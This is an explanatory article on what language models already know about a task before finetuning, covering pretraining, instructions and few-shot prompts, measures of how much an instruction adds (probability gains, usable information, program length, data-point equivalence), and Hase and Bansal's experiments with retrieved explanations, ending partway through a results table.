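# What Language Models Already Know About a Task: Pretraining, Instructions and Few-Shot Examples Without Finetuning

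## The sources of information a model has about a task

A large language model is a neural network that computes likely continuations of a text. People use these models to translate, summarise, answer questions and write software, usually without training them for the particular task. The model's information about the task then comes from the input (the question or passage at hand), any instructions, worked examples or explanations the user adds, and what the model learned in earlier training.

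These sources overlap. An instruction can supply a rule that the model lacks or repeat something the model would have acted on anyway, and the wording alone does not show which. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) asked when explanations can improve a model's answers, given how much a large model already stores and infers.

### Next-token prediction

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the predictions are close to random. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and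 adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion.

In symbols, the model gives a text made of the tokens s₁, …, sₙ the probability

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". To write, it picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

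Pretraining doesn't specify any tasks, but predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge. Completing "The capital of Ethiopia is" takes some geography, and completing the last line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic. The parameters stay fixed after training and retain whatever helped prediction. When researchers write that a model "knows" something, they usually mean only that its parameters make the right continuation likely, at least under some prompts.

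*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, describes a single-task system as estimating p(output | input). A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph may need to be translated or summarised. Both the task and the input can be written as text, so a next-token predictor can take them as one sequence and continue it.

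### Base models and post-trained models

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text and has no special tendency to follow instructions in it. Lecture slides from Linköping University (2024) reproduce two outputs that OpenAI published in 2022, both responding to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, a base model, continues with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, as though the prompt were the first line of a list. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, answers that people went to the moon and sent back pictures of what they saw.

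GPT-3's list is a plausible continuation, and pretraining only teaches a model to produce plausible continuations. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives the example of a good textbook, which sometimes prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A base model might therefore continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and that would be a sound prediction. So a wrong answer from a base model is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

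Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually starts with instruction tuning. The model still predicts next tokens, but it now trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response, with special markers between them, and only errors on the response count toward the training loss. A later step uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Chan and colleagues explain that because the marker before a response has always preceded a successful answer in this training, the likely continuation of an instruction becomes an attempt to carry it out.

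The two kinds of model are now less distinct. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate stage whose data often include code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. The base model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts before its developers made "Think" and "Instruct" versions. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on many instructions with their answers, so results on the original GPT-3 do not necessarily apply to it.

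Finetuning is further training that changes a model's parameters for a particular task or style. A post-trained assistant has been trained to follow instructions in general, but usually not on the specific task a user brings. In that sense, the user of an ordinary chatbot is also working without finetuning.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ways of posing a task without changing any parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, such as "Is this review positive or negative? The soup was cold." A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs, as in "The room was spotless: positive. The lift was broken: negative. The soup was cold:". GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, typically enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations.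 Doing a task from the contents of the prompt is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

Demonstrations can carry information that an instruction leaves out. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. Even a human could not be sure which columns to include or how to lay them out, but a single finished table would make most of this clear.

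### From Addis Ababa to Dessie

Hase and Bansal use a question about two Ethiopian cities to keep the pieces apart.

| Symbol | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Input | How many hours does it take to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie? |
| τ | Instruction | Give travel times by car. |
| e | Explanation | By road the two are 400 km apart; a car averaging 50 km per hour needs about 8 hours. |
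| y | Output | About 8 hours. |

The input s does not determine the answer because it does not specify how the asker is travelling, and a plane, a bus and a walker would each take a different number of hours. Even once we know the trip is by car, the answer still depends on the distance and a realistic speed for that road. Information that the right answer depends on but the input does not state is called hidden task information. Here the instruction supplies a convention, while the explanation supplies background facts and the step from those facts to the answer.

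Hase and Bansal use "explanation" to mean what a person would write if asked why an input has a particular output. Such a text often reveals the answer, as the one in the table does, so their experiment paired inputs only with explanations of other inputs.

Whether a piece of text counts as the input (s) or the task description (τ) depends on how a researcher sets up the task. In some studies of question answering, the question is the whole input. In others, as Hase and Bansal point out, the question is the task description and a document is the input. It is therefore safer to classify text by the information it contributes than by its position in the prompt.

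### The claim of 2021

Finetuning is one way to get from s to y without the instruction. A model trained on enough travel questions with driving times as answers will learn the convention. Hase and Bansal observed that a model might not need this training, because it may already be able to interpret task instructions or may already hold the hidden information in its parameters, accessible "in the right circumstances".

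An instruction is useful if the model can interpret it and doesn't already use the information it supplies. For example, the words "by car" can correct a model that would otherwise have answered a question about the distance between two cities with a flight time. The instruction is unnecessary if the model already answers every such question with a driving time, perhaps because most web pages do.

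A model is more likely to already have information that is public and appears in many texts, such as the road distance between two cities. A haulage firm's rule that all quoted times assume a loaded lorry may not appear in any text, in which case pretraining can supply at best a reasonable guess.

GPT-2 performed some tasks without being trained on them, and GPT-3 performed a much wider range when given instructions and demonstrations. These results suggested that pretraining teaches models to work out a task from text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, tested models on factual questions without giving them documents to consult, and compared this to a closed-book exam. They finetuned the models to answer in this format, so their work is evidence that pretraining stores facts, but weaker evidence that a model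 will produce them without finetuning.

Researchers had collected thousands of explanations for some datasets, but training models on them had not improved performance. Hase and Bansal suspected that for some tasks, people may be unable to tell a model anything it doesn't already know or couldn't infer.

### What it means for an instruction to be redundant

An instruction or explanation is redundant when adding it does not improve a model's answers. If A(s) is the share of correct answers from the input alone and A(τ, s) is the share with the instruction added, the instruction is redundant when A(τ, s) − A(s) is zero or negative. Whether it is redundant depends on the model, the task and the level of performance.

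How much instruction a task needs depends on the model. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's requests, from its programming agent Claude Code for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no code comments by default. Older models had needed it because many of the comments they wrote without it were incorrect.

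What a prompt needs to include also depends on the task. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* recommends revisiting instructions such as "be concise", since GPT-6.2 Astra already tends to write concisely, but it also advises developers to describe their projects' conventions. A model can be concise by default, but it cannot reliably follow the conventions of a codebase it has never seen unless the prompt describes them or the surrounding files make them obvious.

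Whether an instruction is necessary depends on the level of performance required and how performance is measured. A model might get 80% of answers right without an instruction but need it to get 95% right. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested files in which developers leave standing guidance for programming agents. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished sooner. Across all the projects, its success rate rose only from 53.3% to 55.6%. These results suggest that the guidance saved time but added little to correctness, though the figures for the slow test suite come from only a handful of tasks.

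The same idea applies to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a procedure that cuts a correct chain of reasoning short at successive points and makes the model answer immediately. Everything after the earliest cut that still yields the right answer is redundant "for the model itself", though a weaker model or a human reader might well need those steps.

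### When adding an instruction changes nothing

Redundancy in this sense describes an outcome, and quite different causes can produce it. Suppose that an instruction contains exactly the hidden information that a task requires:

| | Model lacks the information | Model already has and uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can use the instruction** | Wrong without it, right with it | Right with or without it |
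| **Model cannot use the instruction** | Wrong with or without it | Right with or without it |

Three of the four cells show no improvement. In the right-hand column, the model already has the information in the instruction. In the lower left, it lacks the information but cannot use the instruction. Someone who looked only at the difference between the scores with and without the instruction could mistake this inability for prior knowledge. A high score without the instruction suggests that the model already had the information, while a low score rules that out as the reason for the lack of improvement.

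Real models often fall between two rows of the table. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts stated a base rate, the share of texts that were of one kind, which the models could not have learned in pretraining because it was specific to the experiment. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 50% to 80%, an ideal judge multiplies its odds of "AI" by four, whatever the text. The base models underused this information, shifting their odds by less than the stated change warranted, while most post-trained models shifted theirs by more.

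Changing an instruction's content also tests whether a model uses it. If "by car" becomes "on foot" and the answer stays at eight hours, the model is not using those words. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made a similar check on four programming agents. When a project's guidance file mentioned the package tool uv, the agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise, so they were following the files. Yet files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by only 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the models may already have learned the relevant Python tools in pretraining, but they did not test less common languages, where the files might have mattered more.

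The table also rests on the assumption that the model lacks information, which is sometimes false. When Khatri inspected attempts that had narrowly failed, the problems were mostly in the programming. One task called for code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that tries again after a failure. No fact about the project would have prevented that mistake. The study covered only 17 tasks and had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so its finding of no overall benefit is weak. The failed attempts still show that an instruction can fail to raise a low score even when the agent can read it and has the facts it needs.

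## Measuring how much an instruction adds to what a model knows

The difference A(τ, s) − A(s) counts each answer as right or wrong. It doesn't change when an instruction only makes a model assign a higher probability to an answer it would have given anyway, and it doesn't show how far the model was from the right answer without the instruction. Researchers have tried finer units: the probability of the right answer, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to do the task, and the number of training examples that a prompt replaces.

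### The change in the probability of the right answer

One can compute a model's probability for the right answer twice, once from the input alone and once with the instruction added. If the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay the same throughout, the instruction adds

log₂ p(y | τ, s) − log₂ p(y | s)

bits. One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability.

Take the trip from Addis Ababa to Dessie again, with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives the driving time by default, with a probability of 0.80 for "about 8 hours". The instruction "Give travel times by car" raises this to 0.96, a gain of log₂(0.96 / 0.80) = 0.26 bits. The instruction is redundant by the accuracy measure, because the model's most probable answer was already correct. Now suppose the asker wants the walking time. Without an instruction, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, and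 the words "on foot" raise it to 0.96, a gain of log₂(0.96 / 0.02) = 5.6 bits. The second instruction is about as long as the first but adds about twenty times as many bits, because it corrects a wrong default.

The result is negative when an instruction makes the right answer less probable. A result close to zero can mean that the model already knew the answer or that it failed to use the instruction. The starting probability p(y | s) helps to distinguish these cases, just as the score without the instruction does for accuracy.

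The main weakness of this measure is that a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, not to meanings. "8 hours", "eight hours" and "about 8 h" split the probability between them, so an instruction that only specifies the format can gain bits without adding anything about travel. The problem is worse with base models. GPT-3 continued the request about the moon landing with more requests, and a model that does this gives any answer a low probability, whatever it learned in pretraining. The measure will then credit many bits to the first words that get the model to answer at all.

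Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, used the same kind of subtraction with frozen models to measure the contribution of the input instead of an instruction. One few-shot prompt contained complete demonstrations, and the other contained the same answers with the inputs left blank. To limit the problem of wording, they numbered the possible answers so that the model only had to produce a single token. They tested eight models on up to seven datasets and repeated the measurements with other randomly chosen demonstrations. Scores from different sets of demonstrations had a median correlation of 0.71, but 22.9% of the correlations were below 0.3. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, gave much noisier scores than GPT-3. The score for one question under one prompt is therefore weak evidence, so it is safer to average over many questions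 and several prompts.

### Usable information

Lu and colleagues adapted an earlier measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which counts only the information that a limited predictor can use. The measure addresses a problem with Claude Shannon's classical theory of information, in which an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out one from the other.

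They start with a set of allowed predictors, called V. This might be every model that one could get by finetuning a particular network. The uncertainty that remains about the output Y after seeing X is the smallest average surprise that any predictor in the set can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct output y after seeing x. The V-information from X to Y is the drop in uncertainty when the predictor gets to see X instead of a blank, written ∅:

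I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this measure equals Shannon's. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Explanations can do the same. If a question already states that the road is 400 km long and the car averages 50 km per hour, writing out the division adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, but it may help a model that divides badly.

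Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the idea to single examples. They finetune one copy of a model, g′, on inputs with their labels and another copy, g, on the labels with blank inputs. The pointwise V-information of an example is then

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

The average over the distribution cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can always ignore its input, but a single example can score below zero, for instance because its label is wrong. The measure also detects changes that accuracy misses. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for too long on a dataset of sentence pairs, V-information fell to its lowest point while accuracy dropped only slightly. The models had become less certain of the correct labels but still mostly chose them.

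To isolate what an instruction adds to an input, one needs the conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced. With the input as the baseline, it reads

I_V(τ → Y | S) = H_V(Y | S) − H_V(Y | S, τ).

Both terms include the input because the words "by car" predict almost nothing about a travel time on their own and become useful only alongside a question about a journey. If we compared a predictor that saw only the instruction with one that saw only the question, the instruction would look worthless.

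However, each term in these formulas requires a newly trained model, and this training can hide how much an instruction helps. Suppose every question in a dataset comes with the same instruction, "by car". A model finetuned without the instruction will learn from the labels that all the times are driving times. The conditional V-information of the instruction is then about zero, even if a frozen model would get most of the questions wrong without it. The measure suits texts that differ between examples, such as explanations.

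Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, used it in this way. They wanted to know how much an explanation contributes beyond restating the question and its answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", their baseline b is the empty explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They finetuned two evaluator models, one to predict the answer from b alone and the other from b together with the real explanation r. The score is

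REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y),

where g′ is the evaluator that sees only b. Human-written explanations scored 1.39 on average in QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, and 0.79 in ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. They scored only 0.08 in e-SNLI, where people had explained why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. Many of the e-SNLI explanations just fill in a template such as "A implies B". So even when people write explanations for a dataset, the texts may contain very little that is new.

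A high REV score doesn't mean that an explanation is true or that it leads to the right answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. The average scores were close, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, but GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA 59%. Both models wrote reasoning that supported whatever answer they went on to give. The baseline also states the answer, so REV measures how well a text justifies an answer that has already been given. The same text might be much more useful, or much less, to a model that doesn't yet have the answer.

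### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how much information has to come from outside a model before it can do a whole task at a given level. They define a task T by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. A program solves the task at level δ if its average score is at least δ. The complexity of the task at that level is the length in bits of the shortest such program:

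C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

C(T at δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them toward its length. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ).

A program written from scratch to solve 90% of school maths problems would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. A program that could call a good language model might need little more than a prompt.

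No general method can find the shortest program. But any program that reaches the required score gives an upper bound, because the shortest one can't be longer than it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores demonstrations, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of each question.
- **Data.** The program stores some training examples, finetunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
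- **Adapters.** The program stores a small set of extra parameters, trained beforehand, and attaches them to the model.

The program's length includes its code and whatever it stores, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding a good prompt or training an adapter. Stored text is compressed with the model itself to about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text, so a predictable phrase adds less length than an arbitrary product code. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, data in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

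The experiments used base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any midtraining. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. The code for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits without the prompt. If these were prompt programs, as seems likely, the prompts accounted for only about 650 and 290 bits, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic or French.

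The last few points of performance cost much more:

| Base model and task | Best score | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, school maths | 67.6% | 5 million bits (about 0.6 MB) |
| Olmo 3 7B, following checkable instructions | 68.5% | 25 million bits (about 3 MB) |
| SmolLM3 3B, school maths | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 GB) |

The SmolLM3 figure is roughly the number of bits needed to store all three billion of the model's parameters at 16 bits each, so it is the length of a complete finetuned model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either model, and the best scores were higher, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on the maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random parameters never got beyond 1.1% on them, even with the same adaptation methods. Pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training greatly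 shortened the program needed to reach it. That shortening may be partly due to the post-training data, which included training examples for both the maths and the instruction-following tests.

These experiments measured only one of the two quantities in the subtraction. Estimating the other, C(T at δ), would mean finding the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not attempt. The results therefore put an upper bound on how much information the models still needed, but don't measure how much they already contained.

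An instruction's length is also a poor guide to its importance. "On foot" takes only a few bits to store, but adding it in the example above corrected a wrong answer.

### How superficial is post-training?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed task complexity to settle a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in their 2023 LIMA study, after finetuning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, most instructions point a model to something it can already do. The hypothesis would also help explain why a well-designed prompt can make a base model act as an assistant without finetuning.

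Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by finetuning base models on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for the model and task. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall. The researchers also compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA copy's answers better 84.4% of the time. Evaluations based on which answer looks better can therefore make a change of style look like competence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute to Lambert (2025) the similar objection that performance on many tasks levels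 off only after a great deal of post-training.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from deeper changes. They froze a base model except for its output layer, which turns the final internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the post-trained version. This recovered all of post-training's improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of its improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement on a test of truthfulness. In one maths problem, which asked for the total price of some pastries, the modified base model copied the post-trained model's orderly layout and correctly calculated the three amounts, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

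Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the objections depend on what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. Their version of the hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a fairly short program can bring a pretrained model to a fairly high score. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curve is compatible with this, since reaching a very high score may take any amount of further information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than their own. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a change to that layer can bring it out.

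The reply works partly by weakening the claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short or how accurate a program has to be, so it is hard to see what would refute their version. Still, the jump to 72.2% is difficult to explain unless the base model could already do most of the maths. It is less clear whether further training teaches new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more reliable, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both.

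### Counting training examples

An older approach expresses the value of a prompt in training data. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, finetuned RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. In one, they added a new output layer that learned to choose among numbered classes. In the other, they wrapped each input in a prompt, such as "Based on the previous passage, …?", and trained the model to fill in a missing word such as "yes" or "no". They then plotted accuracy against the number of training examples for both. If n_layer(a) and n_prompt(a) are the numbers of examples that each method needs to reach accuracy a, the prompt's advantage is the average horizontal gap between the two curves:

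advantage = 1 / (a_max − a_min) × ∫ [n_layer(a) − n_prompt(a)] da,

taken over the range of accuracies, from a_min to a_max, that both methods reach.

On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. Le Scao and Rush also replaced the answer words with random first names, so that the model might have to write "Paul" for "yes". This separates the value of meaningful answer words from the value of everything else about the prompt method:

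| Task | Whole advantage | From meaningful answer words | From the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 150 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 299 | 453 |
| RTE (a smaller set like MNLI) | 282 | 404 | −122 |
| CB (another small set of this kind) | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | −424 | −354 | −70 |

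On the small CB dataset, nearly all the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words. On MNLI, almost none of the benefit could be clearly attributed to their meaning, since the estimate was 150 ± 252. With thousands of examples, the model could learn what "Paul" meant as an answer word. On WiC, the prompt hurt performance.

These numbers apply only to a model that is being trained. Le Scao and Rush expect the two curves to meet eventually, so a prompt that is worth hundreds of examples early on would be worth nothing to a model that has seen enough data. An example is also an inconsistent unit of measurement, because a model usually learns more from the first hundred than from the next hundred. Changing how accuracy is scaled raised the prompt's advantage on some tasks and lowered it on others.

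One can use the same method to put a value on pretraining. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on sums such as 3+4−2=5, leaving out every problem with zero as a term or as the answer. The digit 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10. Some of the models had first been pretrained on English text from which Zeng and colleagues had removed digits and mathematical symbols, apart from common dates and times. They then mixed between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero into the 10,000 training examples and compared how many each kind of model needed to reach the same accuracy:

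reduction = 1 − N_pretrained / N_not pretrained.

Pretraining cut the number of examples needed by 48.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2% to 55.9%. At that rate, if a pretrained model needed 64 examples, a model without pretraining would need about 124. Without any examples of zero, none of the models learned to handle it, pretrained or not, so pretraining on English text made the rules for zero quicker to learn but did not supply them. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the models drew on related words such as "nothing".

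## Inferring the task from the input alone: a controlled experiment

A model trained on enough labelled examples may learn from them the information an instruction would have given. Hase and Bansal wanted to know when this happens and when a model still needs the information in words. This is hard to study with ordinary text because nobody can say exactly what a question leaves unstated or how much of it a model already has. They therefore built an artificial task in which they chose the hidden information themselves, then tried the same method on three existing datasets with human explanations.

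### One list of numbers

Each input is a list of 20 whole numbers. An example from Hase and Bansal starts with 962 and 1, and the other 18 are two 80s, one 40, two 27s, seven 17s and six other numbers that appear once each.

The first number is the index, which stands for four others. Here 962 stands for (80, 40, 17, 27). The second number is the indicator, which selects a pair to count. Here it is 1, which selects 80 and 40; a 2 would select 17 and 27. The label is 1 if the first number of the selected pair appears more often in the list than the second, and 0 otherwise. This list has more 80s than 40s, so its label is 1.

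The explanation for the list is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). Hase and Bansal count this as an explanation because someone who knows how to read it can see why the list has the label 1. They compare the index to the topic of a question and the indicator to the question itself. In the earlier example, the names Addis Ababa and Dessie determine which facts are relevant, much as 962 does here, and the explanation supplies those facts.

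The pair that the indicator doesn't select is a distractor. In this list it gives the same label, since there are more 17s than 27s, but across the dataset the two pairs agree half the time. A model that finds the right four numbers but ignores the indicator and always counts the first pair will therefore be right about 75% of the time.

Hase and Bansal drew the index values at random from 1 to 10,000 and the numbers each index stands for from 1 to 100. A model could not have learned in pretraining that 962 goes with 80, 40, 17 and 27, so it has to learn this from explanations or labelled examples.

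A model can infer the task from the examples alone. Every list that starts with 962 uses the same four relevant numbers, and the test lists use the same index values as the training lists, so a model that memorised the four numbers for each index would not need an explanation. The relevant numbers also fill many of the slots, so a number that keeps recurring is probably one of them.

### Learning the rule from examples

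Hase and Bansal finetuned the base version of RoBERTa, a smaller relative of the model that Le Scao and Rush used, on 5,000 lists. They treated each index value as a separate task and varied the number of tasks from 2 to 500, so that each task had between 2,500 and 10 training examples. They then compared three kinds of input:

- **Task given.** The four numbers appear at the end of the list.
- **Task signalled.** The list includes its index but not the four numbers.
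- **Task inferred.** The list has neither, so the model has only the remaining numbers to go on.

With few tasks, the model reached the same accuracy without the four numbers as with them. With 500 tasks, its accuracy without them fell to 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger version of RoBERTa did better only when there were few tasks. Increasing the number of training lists tenfold, to 100 per task, raised accuracy to 87.11%.

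The 2021 version does not make clear whether the 62.2% applies to lists with or without an index. A shorter version, which Hase and Bansal presented at a workshop in 2022, reports the same main figures for this task and gives 62.2% as the result with the index. So with ten examples per task, the model was far from memorising the table, even though the index in every list identified the row to look up. Leaving the index out made the task even harder.

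### Retrieving explanations

In practice, nobody writes an explanation for each new question before a model answers it, so Hase and Bansal let the model look up explanations of other examples. A second network, the retriever, turns every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The probability of retrieving explanation e for input x is

p(e | x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x)),

where f(e) and f(x) are the two vectors and their product is larger when they are more alike. The classifier reads the input together with a set E of retrieved explanations, and the final prediction is an average over several such sets, weighted by how probable each is:

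p(y | x) = Σ_E p(y | x, E) p(E | x).

In the main version, the system retrieves 36 explanations and divides them into six sets of six. It never uses a training example's own explanation, but each index has ten lists, so nine other examples have an identical explanation.

| Model with 500 tasks | Training lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 5,000 | 62.2% |
| No explanations | 50,000 | 87.11% |
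| Retrieved explanations | 5,000 | Over 98% |
| Retrieved explanations, no index in the lists | 5,000 | 54.7% |

On this task, 5,000 examples with explanations helped more than 50,000 without them. The trained retriever did as well as an ideal one that always found explanations with the right index, and about 7 points better than a retriever with fixed parameters. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The explanations were still available, but the retriever no longer had a good way to find the right one.

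The high score also depends on having stored explanations that exactly fit the test lists. In another experiment, each index appeared in only one training list and the test lists used new index values, so no stored explanation was exactly right. Retrieval still improved accuracy by 7.6 points over the model without explanations when similar index values stood for similar numbers, and by 4.3 points when index values were paired with numbers at random.

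Human explanations are often incomplete, so Hase and Bansal also tested partial explanations. In one version, each explanation had two of the four numbers, so the model had to combine two explanations. Its accuracy was over 98% with an ideal retriever, but 6 to 8 points lower with a trained one. In another version, they shifted each number at random by up to two. Averaging many such explanations would recover the true numbers, but the model reached only about 92% accuracy even with ideal retrieval.

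### Naming the right numbers

The model did worse when the explanations gave only the two numbers that determine the label, which are 80 and 40 for the list above. Its accuracy was about 75% with these shorter explanations and over 99% with the full ones, even though the shorter ones had no distractors and made the indicator unnecessary. The retriever was ideal in both cases. Hase and Bansal think the model was probably predicting 1 whenever either pair favoured that label, which would give 75%.

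A person who has been told about the task will read "80, 40" as an instruction to count those numbers. The classifier only receives two more numbers after a separator at the end of a list. It has to learn what they are for during finetuning, and in this case it didn't. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as we would, and find it perhaps more impressive that the model learned to use the full version of the explanation.

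More data might have helped. Adding 5 to every number in the full explanations made them hard for the model to use after training on a small number of examples, but it learned to use them with more. A model may therefore have to learn what an explanation means from examples, just as it learns the task itself.

Explanations also failed to steer the model away from a coincidence in the training data. Hase and Bansal made the two pairs agree in every training list, so the labels alone couldn't show which pair mattered. In the test lists, the pairs agreed only half the time. Neither kind of explanation led the model to prefer the right pair, and accuracy stayed at or below about 75%. The model still did better with explanations than without them, so they helped it find the relevant numbers.

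This failure is little evidence of how a model that can read "count the 80s and 40s" in English would perform. Hase and Bansal suggest that large models learn to interpret such text in pretraining, as GPT-3 appears to do, but their own classifier had to learn its numeric code from a few thousand examples.

### Three existing datasets

The next test used text and explanations written by people. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One example pairs a sentence about a baby who wants to play with a guitar with the statement "A blonde baby." The right answer is "neutral", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." In SemEval and TACRED, the model classifies the relation between two things or people in a sentence. Their explanations are closer to rules. One TACRED explanation is that the phrase "'s husband" appears between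 the two names and that they are at most five words apart.

Hase and Bansal finetuned RoBERTa with and without retrieved explanations on training sets of different sizes:

| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% | +0.21 (±1.00) |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52% | 86.03% | +0.51 (±0.98) |
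| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90% | 87.55% | −0.35 (±0.92) |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% | +0.35 (±0.79) |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% | +0.52 (±2.29) |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% | −0.03 (±2.24) |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% | +0.28 (±0.81) |
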